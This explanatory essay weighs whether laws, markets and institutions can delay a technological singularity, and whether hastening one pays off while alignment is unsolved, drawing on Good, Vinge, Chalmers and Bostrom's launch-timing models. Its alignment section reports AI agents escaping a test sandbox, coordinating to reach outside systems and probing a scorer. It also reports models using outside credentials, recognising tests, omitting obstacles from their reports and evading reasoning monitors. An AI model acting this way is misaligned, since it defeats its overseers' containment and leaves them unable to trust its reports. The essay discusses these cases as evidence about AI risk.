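# Whether society can delay a technological singularity, and whether hastening one would be good while alignment is unsolved

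## The two questions and the terms they use

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines more intelligent than people drive change faster than people can follow or predict. People who expect one disagree on two questions. The first is how far social factors (law, politics, public opinion, money, war, institutional habit) can change when such machines arrive. The second is whether an earlier arrival would be good while nobody knows how to make the machines reliably do what people intend. According to the news site Common Dreams, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill would prohibit developing superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI work until federal safety rules exist.

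### Good's argument and Vinge's word

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design one better still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good inferred that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Some popular versions of the passage leave out this condition.

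The step from "better" to "explosion" works only if the gains do not shrink too fast from one machine to the next, a condition that Good's short version leaves unstated. Suppose the first redesign raises ability by 50 percent, the next by 25 percent, the one after by 12.5 percent, and so on. Ability then never reaches two and a half times its starting level. If every redesign instead raises ability by 50 percent, the eighteenth brings it to more than a thousand times its starting level.

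Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity" with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. The paper is about how the machines Good described would affect everyone else. Its central comparison, quoted on the blog Afflictor, is with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, while people can run through possibilities in their heads and so change their world far more quickly. Vinge expected a similar jump in pace once something more intelligent than people drives progress, and he saw no reason why that progress would not include creating still more intelligent successors, at still shorter intervals.

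Later writers have tried to make the claim exact. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, breaks it into a quantity (the general intelligence of artificial agents), accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. The growth is the hardest part to specify. Ordinary exponential growth can be slow. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Most advocates have in mind hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity at a finite date. In a model that Thorstad takes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and grows without limit as it approaches month 18.

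Some philosophers, including Thorstad, doubt on non-social grounds that a singularity will occur at all. They argue that claims of such extreme growth need correspondingly strong evidence, and that good ideas usually become harder to find as a field advances. For instance, chipmakers' research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and they kept hardware capacity doubling on schedule only by adding large amounts of labour and capital.

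### AGI, superintelligence, timelines and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, which is roughly what Good meant by an "ultraintelligent machine". Getting from AGI to superintelligence could take months or decades. Much depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

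In *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Raj reported how the loop might run according to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026. Better training methods and algorithms would produce AI systems that are better at research, and those systems would find further improvements. Christiano thinks this could overcome both diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, though he calls the evidence uncertain. He said that if AI research were fully automated, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the world has seen since the Transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, appeared nearly a decade ago.

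In late 2026 a weaker version of the loop is already running, with people still doing part of the work. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI speeds up research and development inside the developer Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 (confidence interval 1.6 to 2.3), according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. METR also thought Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released that month, was unlikely to be able to automate the whole process.

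A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, usually given as a probability distribution. Vinge gave a cruder forecast, that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. He based it largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The survey by Müller and Bostrom that Thorstad cites has the more usual form. Its median respondent among top-cited AI researchers gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance by 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2070. The survey is about a decade old and serves here only to show the format. Every timeline contains assumptions about society, stated or not. For example, someone who extends a hardware trend by thirty years assumes that investors will keep paying for the hardware and that no government will forbid its use.

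Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* treats it as a question of how far people can trust a model to behave as intended in every situation it might meet. Because nobody can test a model in every situation, OpenAI uses proxies and then has to ask how well they carry over to unfamiliar conditions. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, divides the problem into goal alignment and value alignment, according to The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay*. Goal alignment concerns whether a model sticks to particular objectives, and value alignment concerns whether it can generalise from a set of principles. Pachocki thinks value alignment is harder, because smarter machines end up working in environments less and less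 like those they were trained in.

### One law and two questions

If a law limited the computing power used to train any AI model, and this postponed superintelligence by five years, that would answer the factual question of whether society can cause a delay, but people could still disagree about whether the delay was good. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases would point to the patients who die in the meantime, while someone who expects it to escape human control would point to the five extra years of alignment research.

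Suppose instead that everybody agrees waiting would be better. The law might still achieve nothing, because companies could move their training abroad or find methods that need less computing power. So a person can favor waiting and still think the law useless, while someone who opposes waiting may fight the law because they think it would work.

Good's paper contains claims of both kinds. Good opens by stating that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His later argument for an intelligence explosion does not support that claim, because it concerns what follows once the machine exists and would hold even if people ought to delay building it for a century. A case for hurry also needs the premises that humanity is in serious trouble without the machine and that the machine will be docile.

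### Three meanings of "reason for delay"

People who call a social obstacle a "reason for delay" may mean any of three things, and the training law can illustrate them all.

A forecaster uses the term to mean a cause. If she thinks a law has a 30 percent chance of passing and would delay the singularity by three years, her expected date becomes 0.9 years later, whatever she thinks of the law.

Someone who wants superintelligence soon may use "reason for delay" to mean an obstacle. On this reading, a law that slows development is a nuisance, and the sensible response is to repeal it or find a way around it. This assumes that superintelligence ought not to be delayed.

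Someone who wants to wait means a justification. Strictly speaking, the statute itself justifies little. The justification for waiting would be the danger the legislators had in mind, together with whatever respect people owe to a legislature's decisions.

People can read the Sanders and Casar bill in all three ways. Sanders defends restrictions by citing the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Opponents of slowing down reply that the United States must not let China develop superintelligence first, so they see any American restriction as a handicap. A forecaster would ask whether the bill has enough votes to pass.

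Confusing these senses leads to bad inferences. A law that politicians pass for foolish reasons delays training just as a wise one would, so a forecaster who leaves out social causes because she finds them irrational will predict too early a date, even if she is right that they are irrational. A sound argument for waiting causes no delay if nobody acts on it. Showing that society *will* resist is also not evidence about whether it should.

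### Why alignment counts as unsolved in late 2026

The evaluative question would be much easier if developers could already align a superintelligence, but their own statements show that they cannot. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, concedes that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. OpenAI therefore also uses sandboxes (closed environments meant to cut a model off from outside systems), monitoring, and safeguards that block dangerous actions.

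Sandboxes can fail too, as OpenAI learned in July. It was testing the hacking abilities of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that ran on an unreleased model. The agents escaped the test environment and gained access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. They had discovered one another and coordinated. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack.

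According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, the agents were looking for answers to the task they were working on, whereas METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked. Either way, they pursued something connected with the test by means that no one at OpenAI intended, which is the kind of failure alignment is supposed to prevent. Altman called the episode the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy, and OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards. It has since built a test modeled on the incident. The Insider reports that GPT-6 Cyber overstepped its limits in under 1 percent of trials in that test, compared with about 5 percent for its predecessor.

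In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released with the models on September 1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic kept the "low" rating in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and again in November for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model.

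The "low" grade applies to present models, so it is compatible with alignment being unsolved. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to act against their overseers unnoticed); that the expected harm from known misalignment is low; that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely; and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the damage from other kinds of misalignment. The first claim depends on what the models cannot do, so it weakens as they improve. It has already weakened slightly, because Mythos 5.2 showed stronger covert capabilities than earlier models, as Mowshowitz notes from its system card, though Anthropic did not consider them strong enough to overturn its conclusion.

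The test results have improved. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. But the newest models also said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall may therefore come from models recognising the test.

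It is unclear how much this matters. OpenAI found that models which often reason about the test itself heeded warnings *more* in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would fear. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in production, so the tests do measure something. Yet OpenAI's latest results are less reassuring than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, reports that the company's new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, its September flagship, on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. The stronger of the two, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's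 "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

People inside the companies are blunter than the grades suggest when they discuss systems more capable than these. Altman has said he believes "no lab has solved alignment". Pachocki wrote in September that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Christiano expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if developers build it without more robust alignment than they have now.

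## Whether society can hold back a singularity

Developers who cannot yet align a superintelligence might want more time, and whether they could get it depends on what determines when a singularity happens. Some people who expect one think that laws, wars and economic slumps would hardly delay it, because somebody will always have a strong reason to continue the work. Others think the timing depends on how much people want the machines, how much they invest in them and how quickly their institutions can change.

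### The argument from competition

In his 1993 paper, Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, and that work towards it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that advances in automation give their owners such compelling economic, military or even artistic advantages over competitors that forbidding them by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

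He was also confident for a less familiar reason, which was that AI was only one of the routes he described. Large computer networks might "wake up", links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman, and biologists might improve the human brain. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building AI from nothing, and noted that people were already doing it, often without recognising it. A law against training AI models would leave all of this legal. This argument is weaker in 2026, because AI is so far ahead of the other routes that a law stopping AI alone would probably still delay a singularity.

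Vinge took only technical obstacles seriously. At a workshop in 1992, most participants expected computers to match the brain's raw power within ten to forty years, but a few conjectured that single neurons compute far more than generally believed. If so, the hardware of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude short of the brain's power, and progress might level off before anything "woke up". He described no comparable scenario in which politics stops the process, but he thought people could influence how it begins, much as a small push can determine where an avalanche starts.

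In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reports hearing the same reasoning at West Point, the US military academy. He asked cadets and staff whether the American government might try to prevent the creation of human-level AI. They agreed that it would not, because prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. An informal conversation is weak evidence about what governments will do, but it illustrates Vinge's mechanism, in which people who fear a technology may refuse to restrain it because they fear a rival's version more.

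Still, Vinge's argument doesn't fully support his conclusion. His reasoning applies to a ban that only some countries adopt. If all governments shared the fear and enforced the ban, "someone else" would have to be a group hiding from all of them, and he did not argue that such a group could succeed. Its chances would depend on how much equipment the work takes and how easily inspectors could find it.

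Even if someone else goes ahead, they may take longer. Suppose the leading country is on course for superintelligence in 2032 and its nearest rival for 2036. If the leader stops and the rival continues at its own pace, someone else gets there first, as Vinge said, but superintelligence arrives four years later. The delay would be longer if the rival had been copying the leader's methods, and shorter if it responded by spending more or by hiring the leader's researchers. Researchers use formal models of races to try to work out which effect is larger.

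### The technology tree

In 2025 the founders of Mechanize made a historical case for the argument in the essay *The future of AI is already written*. Their company builds simulated work environments in which AI developers can train and test their agents, and its stated aim is to automate all work. The essay argues that people discover technologies more than they choose them. It describes possible inventions as a tree whose shape depends on physical law, and it offers two kinds of evidence. Separate inventors often arrive at the same device at about the same time, once the prerequisites exist. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876. Societies with no contact, such as those of the Americas and Eurasia before Columbus, also developed many of the same things.

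The founders then apply this to AI. They argue that somebody will build systems that replace workers completely, because such systems will be worth far more than tools that help workers. In their view, the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had given up, Gray would probably have produced a telephone soon anyway. It is much weaker evidence that a rule binding everybody would fail to delay an invention, because such a rule would have stopped Gray as well. The comparison between continents even counts against a fixed schedule. Writing appeared in Mesoamerica more than two thousand years after it appeared in Mesopotamia. Nobody decided on that gap, and geography probably explains part of it, but it shows that societies can develop the same technology at very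 different times.

Mechanize also has a commercial interest in the thesis. It earns money by helping laboratories automate work, and if somebody will automate everything anyway, it can say that taking part does no extra harm. The thesis may still be true, but this interest is a reason to judge the historical evidence without relying on the founders' confidence. Their conclusion assumes that people can change the date of full automation. If a company can hasten it, a government can presumably postpone it by closing that company and others like it.

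### Kurzweil's curves

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* popularized the idea, plots how much computation a dollar has bought since about 1900. He finds that the amount rose smoothly through two world wars and the Great Depression. If upheavals on that scale barely disturbed the trend, it is natural to infer that ordinary politics will not disturb it either.

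Kurzweil explains that progress doesn't depend on any single kind of device continuing to improve. Each one follows an S-curve: it improves slowly at first, then rapidly, then levels off, by which time engineers have turned to another. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. When a critic asked whether he was choosing points that fit the curves he wanted, Kurzweil replied that the trends become clearer as he adds more points. According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, he is even surer of his 2005 prediction in his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

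This record is poor evidence about deliberate restraint, because nobody was trying to restrain computing. If anything, the wars helped it, since the British government paid for code-breaking machines and the US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, to help win the war. A law against training large models would try to restrict the kind of work that these governments subsidised.

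Delays are also hard to see on a logarithmic chart. Suppose that computation per dollar doubles every two years, and that progress then stops for three years before resuming at the old rate. Every later value is lower than it would have been by a factor of about 2.8. On a chart that spans twelve orders of magnitude, this gap takes up less than 4 percent of the height, and most readers would take it for noise. But anything that depends on reaching a given level of computing power after the pause happens three years later.

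*A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprints a 1998 comment by the futurist Anders Sandberg. He attributed Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, to the industry's own expectations and to growing demand for computing power, and he thought it could change if those changed. He compared it with population growth, which was roughly exponential for a long time and then slowed as parents came to expect their children to survive and as education and family planning spread. The fall in chipmakers' research productivity fits his account well, since the doubling has depended on their willingness to spend more.

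Computing may also be a special case. *Singularity draft review* (2005), published on the academic blog Crooked Timber, points out that technological change outside computing had become very slow, and that the average American spent more time in the car on basic errands than a generation earlier. Advocates of the singularity reply that advances in computing and biotechnology will make such limits irrelevant. This reply is reasonable for AI itself, because AI runs on computers, but less convincing for a singularity that is supposed to transform everything else as well.

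Kurzweil's record of computing progress could only come from a civilisation that survived its wars, so the two world wars are little evidence of how computing would fare after a nuclear one. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson worries that human folly now operates on a planetary scale and might leave nobody to start over.

Some people who wanted a singularity also disliked this fatalism. According to *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, a post to an enthusiasts' mailing list, Kurzweil believes in "the inevitability of his curves, not in activism", and so leaves no role for individuals who want to bring a singularity about or make it go well. The complaint is fair, because if nothing people do can delay the date, it is hard to see how they could bring it forward.

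### Eventual arrival and the date of arrival

Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is a more careful version of the idea of inevitability. It is that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless they effectively stop developing science and technology.

The conjecture applies only if development efforts continue, and extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation would end them. Bostrom also allows that the conjecture could be false even if research continues. Some physically possible technology might be too difficult ever to develop, or people might go on developing other things and never build it. A permanent ban on superintelligence, in a world that otherwise kept innovating, would be a counterexample of the second kind. Anyone who applies the conjecture to superintelligence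 therefore assumes that no ban would last forever.

The conjecture contains no dates, and a simple model shows how much room this leaves. Suppose that superintelligence requires a fixed amount of work W, and that people do this work at a rate r(t) that can vary over time. Superintelligence then arrives at the time T when the total reaches W:

∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt = W

If W is 20 and the normal rate is 1 per year, superintelligence arrives in year 20. If people work at half the normal rate for the first ten years, it arrives in year 25. If they stop for ten years, it arrives in year 30. If they double the rate from the start, it arrives in year 10. Bostrom's conjecture holds in all these cases, although the dates differ by up to 20 years. Superintelligence fails to arrive only if the work stops permanently or slows so quickly that the total never reaches 20.

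The model is crude, partly because W may shrink while people wait, as computers become cheaper or scientists in other fields make useful discoveries. A ten-year stop would then delay the singularity by less than ten years. But the model does show why people may be able to move the date of a singularity even if it will come eventually. Even if the total is certain to reach W, the date is fixed only if r(t) is the same whatever society does.

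Vinge came close to granting this in 1998, when he described superhuman intelligence as a plausible eventuality "if our technical progress proceeds for another few years". John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, responded to Kurzweil in *The Reality Club* (Sawyer and McCarthy, 2002). He agreed that people would develop human-level AI and that it would revolutionise society, but he objected to putting a date on it. He thought the field still needed fundamental conceptual advances, which might take five years or 500, though he doubted they would take 500.

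McCarthy's uncertainty about ideas also makes the effect of social obstacles uncertain. If progress depends on one new insight, a law that halts large experiments for a decade might delay it by ten years, or not at all if the insight would not have come in that decade anyway. If progress comes mainly from more computing power, as it largely has in recent years, the law's effect is easier to predict and probably larger.

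### Chalmers on defeaters

Chalmers gives the clearest account of how society could hold back a singularity. He reconstructs Good's argument in three steps. People will create human-level AI, that AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and that in turn will lead to superintelligence. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, and he qualifies every step with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems.

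The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in an article carried by IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of technology, took Chalmers's phrase "absent defeaters" to mean "absent anything that may get in the way". On that reading, the argument would say little more than that superintelligence will come unless something stops it. But Chalmers defines a defeater more narrowly, as something that leaves people with the capacity but keeps them from using it. Diminishing returns that prevented an explosion would not count, because they would show that the capacity was never there, and his argument would fail. The distinction is useful to anyone interested in social causes because it separates what people cannot do from what they can do but don't.

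He divides defeaters on the principle that someone who can do something, is motivated enough to do it and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. So if people who can build superintelligence do not, either their circumstances are bad (a situational defeater) or they are not motivated enough (a motivational defeater).

Situational defeaters include disasters, such as a global war or an accident with self-replicating nanotechnology, and shortages of resources. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature eventually stall because they run short of something such as energy. He nonetheless expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of improving AI, and he thinks something similar holds for money and other social resources. He extends the point to money too quickly. An engineer can estimate how much energy a given amount of computing will need, but funding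 depends on what investors believe, and they can change their minds within weeks. A funding slump is also partly motivational, since researchers lose their jobs because investors have chosen to withdraw.

Motivational defeaters include disinclination and active prevention. As a singularity approaches, most people may not want to create the systems that would lead to it, and opponents may use legal, financial or military means to stop those who do. The systems themselves might also decline to build successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they conclude that successors would not be in their own interests.

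Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any defeaters. He offers little direct argument for this ranking and seems to reach it largely by elimination. He sees little reason to believe that human intelligence is near a physical limit, he expects more intelligent designers to make large advances, and he expects resources to suffice. That leaves disasters and human choice. He says he cannot exclude disasters but does not explain why they are less likely than a refusal to build. The case for taking motivation seriously may be stronger than he makes it, because a motivational defeater requires no bad luck, only that enough people with power over the work come to think it too dangerous.

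An advocate of the singularity might answer that one highly intelligent system that greatly values building its successors would be enough to overcome everyone else's reluctance. Chalmers accepts this if that system is the first of its kind, but if others exist before it, they might control it and prevent a singularity. He also doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. However, a ban that collapsed after fifteen years would still have delayed a singularity, and it would not count against his conclusion, because his time limits run to centuries.

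Chalmers meant "centuries" as a cautious outer limit, and he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at more than one half. In a reply, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) misreads Chalmers's time limits as meaning that superintelligence will not arrive within the lifetime of anyone now alive.

### Effort and money

Even without a ban, people may delay a singularity simply by not trying very hard to create one. In 2006 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". According to The New Atlantis (2009), he said at a conference three years later that seven years were left, but added that the original ten had assumed people would really try. If he was right, a lack of effort was already delaying the singularity.

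His countdown is hard to reconcile with the caveat. If the ten years begin only when people make the effort, and they had not made it by 2009, then all ten years were still left. The caveat also makes the forecast very hard to refute. No singularity had happened by the end of 2016, but a defender can say that nobody really tried. To test the claim, someone would have had to specify in advance how much money and how many researchers count as trying.

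Later events give Goertzel some support. Companies eventually spent vastly more on AI, and AI improved quickly. However, they spent most of the money on training very large neural networks, whereas he had proposed combining many different approaches. So it is reasonable to think that funding brought the date closer, but much less clear that his own programme would have succeeded in ten years with funding.

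The economist Robin Hanson also makes investment central, but reaches a very different result. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) treats economic growth as the outcome of a market for capital, in which technology determines demand and human nature determines supply. In the familiar, slow mode of growth, impatience limits investment, because people want a certain return before they will give up spending now for more later. In a fast mode, returns would be so high that only the world's total wealth would limit investment. Hanson inferred from historical trends that the change from slow to fast might come in about a century and a half.

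A new technology could bring the change forward, but only if it greatly raised the return on the least profitable project that the world would still invest in, so it would have to be useful almost everywhere. AGI is an obvious candidate, but a system that was brilliant only at mathematics would not qualify. Hanson and Goertzel disagreed by more than a century about the likely date, but both thought it depended on how much people choose to invest.

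### Slow institutions and fast laboratories

Max More, a philosopher and an early advocate of using technology to enhance human beings, thought organisations would be the main brake on a singularity. In his 1998 comment, which Brin and colleagues reprinted, he had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow at once, and doubted even more that it would transform the world in days or weeks. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines to change the world, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to redesign how they worked. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". In June 2025 he began a series on the subject in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, with an essay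 titled "Putting Brakes on the Singularity".

Most of the brakes he described in 1998 take effect only after superintelligence exists. They could postpone or prevent the singularity by slowing the changes superintelligence brings, but they would not delay superintelligence itself. They therefore do little to reassure someone who worries about losing control of the first superintelligence, unless its need for human cooperation also limits the harm it can do.

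One of More's points does apply earlier. Even a mind that thinks very fast has to run experiments and wait for the results, and speed alone does not give it better ideas about intelligence. If improving an AI system requires long training runs, automated researchers will have to wait for them, as human researchers do.

Vinge was not persuaded by general appeals to friction, and in effect asked for a mechanism. When the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford suggested that some "resistive term" would always spoil a singularity, Vinge replied that it would be interesting to see how the term would manifest itself, and that some supposedly immutable barriers might be misconceptions.

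In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish four processes that move at different speeds: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, their adoption, and the spread of the technology through the economy. Where mistakes can injure people, organisations adopt AI slowly because they have to establish that it is safe. Even useful technology takes a long time to bring its full benefits if people must reorganise around it. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods to suit electricity, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades too, and they reject the idea that the technology determines its own future.

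This account is persuasive for hospitals and factories, but slow adoption by firms need not slow research inside AI laboratories. A hospital that wants AI to make diagnoses needs clinical evidence, regulatory approval, trained staff and somebody to take responsibility for errors. An AI developer that wants a model to write its training code needs far less, because its staff built the tool and can check much of the output by running it, and a mistake usually wastes some computing time. METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research concerns this kind of setting. If recursive self-improvement happens inside a few companies, it could run far ahead of the rest of the economy, and outsiders would learn little from slow progress in hospitals about how close superintelligence was.

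Narayanan and Kapoor's partial answer is that the development of methods also has speed limits, because a capable system can learn some things only from use in the real world. Developers of self-driving cars, for instance, had to move onto public roads gradually and gather data at each stage. How much this slows development depends on the task. A programmer can often test a change within seconds, while a drug trial takes years. AI research is closer to programming, although the largest experiments are slow and expensive.

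Slow adoption can also affect AI research through the laboratories' finances. AI companies pay for computing power partly out of revenue and partly with money from investors who expect revenue later. If customers adopt AI too slowly, investors will eventually cut back and research will slow. That could take a long time, because an investor who believes superintelligence is near may fund years of losses, and a government that wants it for military reasons may not care about commercial demand.

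## The case for hurrying although alignment is unsolved

If laws, investors and institutions can move the date of a singularity by years, people have to decide whether to hasten or delay it. Good's case for hurrying depended on the premises that people are in serious trouble without an ultraintelligent machine and that the machine will be docile. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supports the first premise by pointing out that everyone now alive will die, most within a few decades. He replaces the second with a probability that superintelligence will kill everyone, and asks how high that probability can be before people now alive would do better to wait.

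### Surgery and Russian roulette

In deciding whether to launch superintelligence, Bostrom argues, humanity is like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live for several more months. They might die on the operating table, but if they survive they gain many years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on how dangerous the surgery is, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to turn up before the heart fails. Some critics of AI development instead compare launching superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects that comparison because it implies that people who refuse to play are safe, when about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes.

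His simplest model, which he calls go/no-go, compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He judges each option by the remaining life expectancy it would give people now alive. This reflects a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose.

Without superintelligence, he gives the average person about 40 more years. (Global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30, and he rounds the difference.) With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everybody's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that constant rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

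(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life before it, the limit would be 98.6 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would drop to 33 percent, which is still far above Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent.

The 97 percent figure is a break-even point between two extreme options, and it is of little use in deciding what to do when waiting is possible. A patient who would accept a very dangerous operation rather than have none might still sensibly wait a year for a better surgeon.

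### When to launch

In Bostrom's next model, people can therefore wait while safety research lowers the catastrophe probability, the chance that launching at a given time kills everyone. He writes m₀ for the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent) and m₁ for the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, a catastrophe probability that starts at p₀ falls to p₀e^(−rt) after t years, where r = −ln(1 − g). If g is 10 percent, r is about 0.105. He also includes a discount rate ρ, which measures how much less people care about a year of life the further off it is.

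To find the best date, imagine someone who is still alive and could either launch now or wait slightly longer. Let p be the catastrophe probability at that moment and V = 1/(m₁ + ρ) the number of discounted years a successful launch would give them. For each year of waiting, they gain a year of ordinary life, plus rpV because the launch becomes safer. They lose (m₀ + ρ)(1 − p)V, because they may die before the launch and because the benefits start later. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gains equal the loss:

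1 + rpV = (m₀ + ρ)(1 − p)V

Substituting for V and solving for p gives the launch threshold:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r)

In this model, it is best to launch as soon as the probability of catastrophe is at or below a threshold, p*. If the probability starts at p₀, above the threshold, and falls exponentially at rate r per year, the wait is ln(p₀/p*)/r years. With no safety progress and no discounting, the threshold is 97.1 percent, the same as in the go/no-go model.

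If safety improves by 10 percent a year and people do not discount, the threshold is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6 percent. A catastrophe probability that starts at 20 percent takes about 8 months to fall that far, and one that starts at 50 percent takes about 9.4 years. With a 3 percent discount rate, the threshold falls to 15.1 percent and the waits grow to 2.6 and 11.3 years.

A moderate wait can give people a higher life expectancy than either launching at once or waiting decades. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 50 percent and there is no discounting, launching at once gives the average person 700 expected years. Waiting 9.4 years raises that to about 910, even though a fifth of the people now alive would die in the meantime. Waiting 30 years would reduce the probability of catastrophe to about 2 percent, but so many people would die first that the average would fall to about 670.

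The waits below are Bostrom's, and the thresholds follow from his formula.

| Yearly safety progress | Discount rate | Launch threshold | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 69.3% | none | none |
| 1% | 3% | 37.3% | none | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 0 | 18.6% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| 10% | 3% | 15.1% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 0 | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
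| 50% | 3% | 3.2% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

Very slow safety progress can favour launching at once. If the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent and safety work cuts that risk by 1 percent a year, waiting a year lowers it by only half a percentage point. In the same year, 2.5 percent of people die of other causes, and half of them would have survived a launch, so the average person's chance of reaching the new era falls by about 1.25 points, which outweighs the gain in safety. If safety work cut the risk by 10 percent a year, waiting would remove five points of risk for the same loss.

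Very fast progress also shortens the wait, because the work is soon finished. The longest waits come in between. From a starting risk of 95 percent, without discounting, the best wait is 16.9 years at 0.1 percent progress, 31.4 years at 1 percent, 15.5 years at 10 percent and 4.8 years at 50 percent. (Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years for the second of these. A reader who recalculated it on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, found the error, and the formula confirms the correction.)

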